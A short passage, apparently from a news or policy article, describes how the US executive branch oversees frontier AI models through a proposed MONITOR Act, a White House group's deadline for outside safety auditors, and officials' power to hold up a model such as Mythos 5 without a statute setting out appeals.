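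The executive branch has acted without waiting for a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to approving models. They also write that a White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Officials can already hold up a frontier model, as they did with Mythos 5, but no statute written for the purpose sets out when they may do so or how a developer can appeal.
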